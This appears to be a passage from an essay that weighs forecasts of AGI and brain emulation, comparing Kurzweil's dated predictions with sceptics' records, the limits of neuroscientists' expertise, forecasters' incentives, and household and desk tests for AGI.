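Kurzweil has made more predictions with specific dates than almost anyone, about both brains and AI. In a 1999 book he described life in 2019, and volunteers later graded 105 of his predictions for that year. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide about the rest. Many of the failed predictions concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls so lifelike that people could mistake the image for somebody in the room. His predictions for 2009 were considerably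 more accurate.

Those predictions were mostly about consumer technology, so they are weak evidence about AGI, but they suggest that Kurzweil tends to expect things too soon. His main predictions about minds and brains have later deadlines. *The Singularity is Far* (Linden, 2011) quotes the ones about nanobots (microscopic robots) in the brain and about uploading. The others come from *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), and PC Gamer.

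| Kurzweil's prediction | Deadline | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanobots enter the brain through its capillaries and create virtual reality | Late 2020s | Nobody has built them |
| A functioning artificial brain | 2029 | Very unlikely if it means a copy of a human brain |
| Computers match people wherever people were still ahead in 2017 | 2029 | Open |
| Scans detailed enough to upload a person's mind | Late 2030s | Open, but earlier than specialists expect |
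| Nanobots expand human intelligence a millionfold | 2045 | Open |

The prediction about computers has held up much better than those about brains. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) listed Kurzweil's date of 2029 as one extreme of opinion among AI experts. Hassabis now predicts 2028 or 2029, and the median date in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers has moved much closer to Kurzweil's.

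Kurzweil may turn out to be right that AGI will arrive by 2029 but wrong about how engineers would build it. Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010) reported that he expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain by about 2030, and called this the first step towards machines more powerful than a brain. Engineers have made much progress in AI without that step. Kurzweil correctly expected cheaper computing to transform AI. But even if AGI arrives by 2029, his dates for nanobots and uploading will be no more believable, because those technologies depend on biology.

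### The sceptics' record

David Linden, a neurobiologist at Johns Hopkins University who had studied memory for 28 years, answered Kurzweil in 2011. He accepted that scientists were collecting data about the brain at an exponential rate, but argued that their understanding was growing only steadily. He compared this to sequencing the human genome, which produced an enormous amount of data and some useful surprises, though nobody could tell from the finished sequence what makes people human. He said much the same of the Allen Brain Atlas, which shows where almost every gene is active in a mouse's brain.

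Linden's objection to the nanobots was more concrete. Kurzweil wanted them to be seven microns across, about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body. Linden compared one to a Volkswagen Beetle in a car park of large SUVs, parked half an inch apart with vital cables filling the gaps. The robot would have to get through without breaking anything, carry its own power and escape the brain's immune cells. None of this seemed impossible to him in principle, but he thought it was far too much to achieve by the late 2020s.

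Linden has been right so far, since Kurzweil still described the nanobots as a future technology in the interview that PC Gamer describes. Cannon (2011) answered Linden much as he answered Allen, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* that a good enough scan could make understanding the brain unnecessary. But nobody has such a scan of a human brain.

Linden's essay is about brain implants and uploading. He didn't say when AGI would arrive or name anything AI would be unable to do, so his success is no evidence that AGI is distant.

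Sceptical claims about AI itself have a weaker record. In 2019 Zador suggested that AI should aim to match a mouse first, but language models became good at language and mathematics without doing so. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2017 that the techniques of the time weren't strong enough for hard problems in language and common sense. He thought machines might need 20 to 50 years, or until between 2037 and 2067, to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. He may have underestimated what networks could do, since they reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. But his dates could still prove right, because models still make mistakes on slightly changed versions of familiar problems.

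The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Axios that by 2029 machines would be only as smart as a mouse. Whether his forecast is right depends on the definition of "smart". If it means skill at language or mathematics, machines had already passed that level by 2025, but if it means finding food and avoiding danger in an unfamiliar field, he may have overestimated them.

Other claims have no date by which they could be confirmed. Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, has said that no engineering can reproduce the brain. Only a successful copy of a brain could refute that claim.

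People closer to AI have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The finding isn't about neuroscientists, and it relies on benchmarks, which may overstate AI's abilities. Still, it is a reason to be wary of late forecasts for artificial general intelligence that are based mainly on what AI cannot do yet.

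### What neuroscientists are expert in

These cases suggest that neuroscientists are worth listening to about brain emulation, though not all equally. To predict when somebody will emulate a brain, it helps to know how hard it is to record from living tissue, how much a wiring diagram leaves out and how often promising methods fail. Linden and many of Markram's critics used this kind of knowledge. But Markram was also a distinguished neuroscientist, with important discoveries about the role of synapses in learning, and he was still badly wrong about his own project. Experts outside a project may judge its timetable better than the person who runs it.

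The same knowledge is much less useful for predicting what machine learning will do. AI forecasters need to know how quickly models improve as engineers add data and computing power, which tasks have answers that a program can check, and how well skills carry over between tasks. Few neuroscientists study these questions. They can contribute more when an argument about AI depends on a fact about brains. McClelland's theory of the hippocampus and cortex, for example, helps explain why continual learning is hard, but it doesn't show how soon engineers will find another solution.

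AI researchers' expertise may not help them much in predicting dates either. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that AI experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed. The 2012 paper is therefore no longer a reason to ignore the experts, but the correction doesn't show that they forecast well.

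### Who gains from which forecast

Almost everyone who gives a date has something to gain from it. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, doubted that the Human Brain Project would have won its funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the funding system favoured the least realistic forecast, because a team that promised a good brain atlas and some epilepsy models by 2023 might have lost to one that promised to simulate a whole brain.

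Companies face similar pressure from investors, and AI companies can raise more money if investors think AGI is near. The Carboncopies Foundation warned that brain emulation could lose the credibility it had gained over decades because of Eon's publicity, for the sake of one company's investment round. According to Open Brain Institute (2025), Markram has also founded an AI company, inait, which offers "adaptive generalizable intelligence" and uses the institute's digital brains. Fortune (2020) reported that the founders of Cortical Labs, which puts living neurons on chips, had decided that human-level intelligence required human neurons. Kurzweil's reputation helped to sell courses at Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for nine days, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

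Sceptics have interests as well. A neuroscientist who says that the brain will take many more decades to understand is also implying that neuroscience needs decades more funding. Some critics of the Human Brain Project came from fields that had lost their place in it, and Markram says that money was part of the dispute. Those interests were a reason to check the critics' argument, but they were still right about the project's goal.

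It is harder to correct for how neuroscientists' expectations affect where they work. A neuroscientist who expects AGI in a few years has a good reason to join an AI laboratory, and one who expects it in a century has a good reason to keep studying fly brains. Those who join then see unreleased systems, work among people who share their expectations, and may own shares in the company. So when neuroscientists inside AI laboratories give early dates, some of the agreement between them comes from who chose to work there. The same is true when neuroscientists in universities give late dates. Hassabis and Marblestone are informative because of what they know, but it would be misleading to treat their forecasts as a sample of what neuroscientists think.

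### A household test and a desk test

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the machine has to do. Two tests make the difference clear.

In the household test, a robot has to work for a month in a home it has never seen. It has to cook, wash up, do the laundry and keep out of a toddler's way, without a person controlling it remotely. In the desk test, a company gives a program a computer account and the same introduction as a new employee. The program has to learn from its mistakes, and after a year its colleagues decide whether it has done the job as well as a capable person. To count as AGI in the cognitive sense, it would have to pass in nearly every job that people can do at a desk.

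The table sorts some of the forecasts by what they require. Most were answers to somebody else's question, so the fit is rough.

| Forecaster | Date | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | Pass the desk test |
| Kurzweil, 2017 | 2029 | Match people wherever they were still ahead |
| Marblestone, 2025 | About 2035 | Transform the economy and science, probably through desk work first |
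| Marcus, 2017 | 2037 to 2067 | Read and reason as fluently as people, which is part of the desk test |
| Potter, 2015 | After 2115 | Pass the household test and convince people that it is human |
| Brooks, 2017 | After 2117 | Be recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as a person |
| Robin Hanson, 2017 | About 2117 with brain emulation, 2217 to 2417 without | Be as capable as a brain, and so replace people in almost all jobs |

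Taken together, the dates cover almost four centuries. Those of Hassabis, Marblestone and Marcus, which mainly concern desk work, cover about 40 years.

Brooks's forecast shows how much the answer depends on the question. *IEEE Spectrum* asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, but he chose to answer when robots would be as intelligent and as conscious as people, and said "well over 100 years." In the same interview he predicted that within 20 years most baby boomers would have robotic devices at home to help them stay independent. The two forecasts could both be right, because a device that helps someone out of a chair is far simpler than a robot as intelligent and conscious as a person.

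Using the same definition doesn't remove every disagreement. Hanson, an economist and author of a book about a society of brain emulations, was thinking about ordinary jobs, and he still expected AI without emulation to take two to four centuries. Hassabis expects a program that can do desk work within three years. They disagree about how much machine learning can achieve, and a program that passed the desk test in the 2030s would be strong evidence against Hanson, even if robots still couldn't load a dishwasher.
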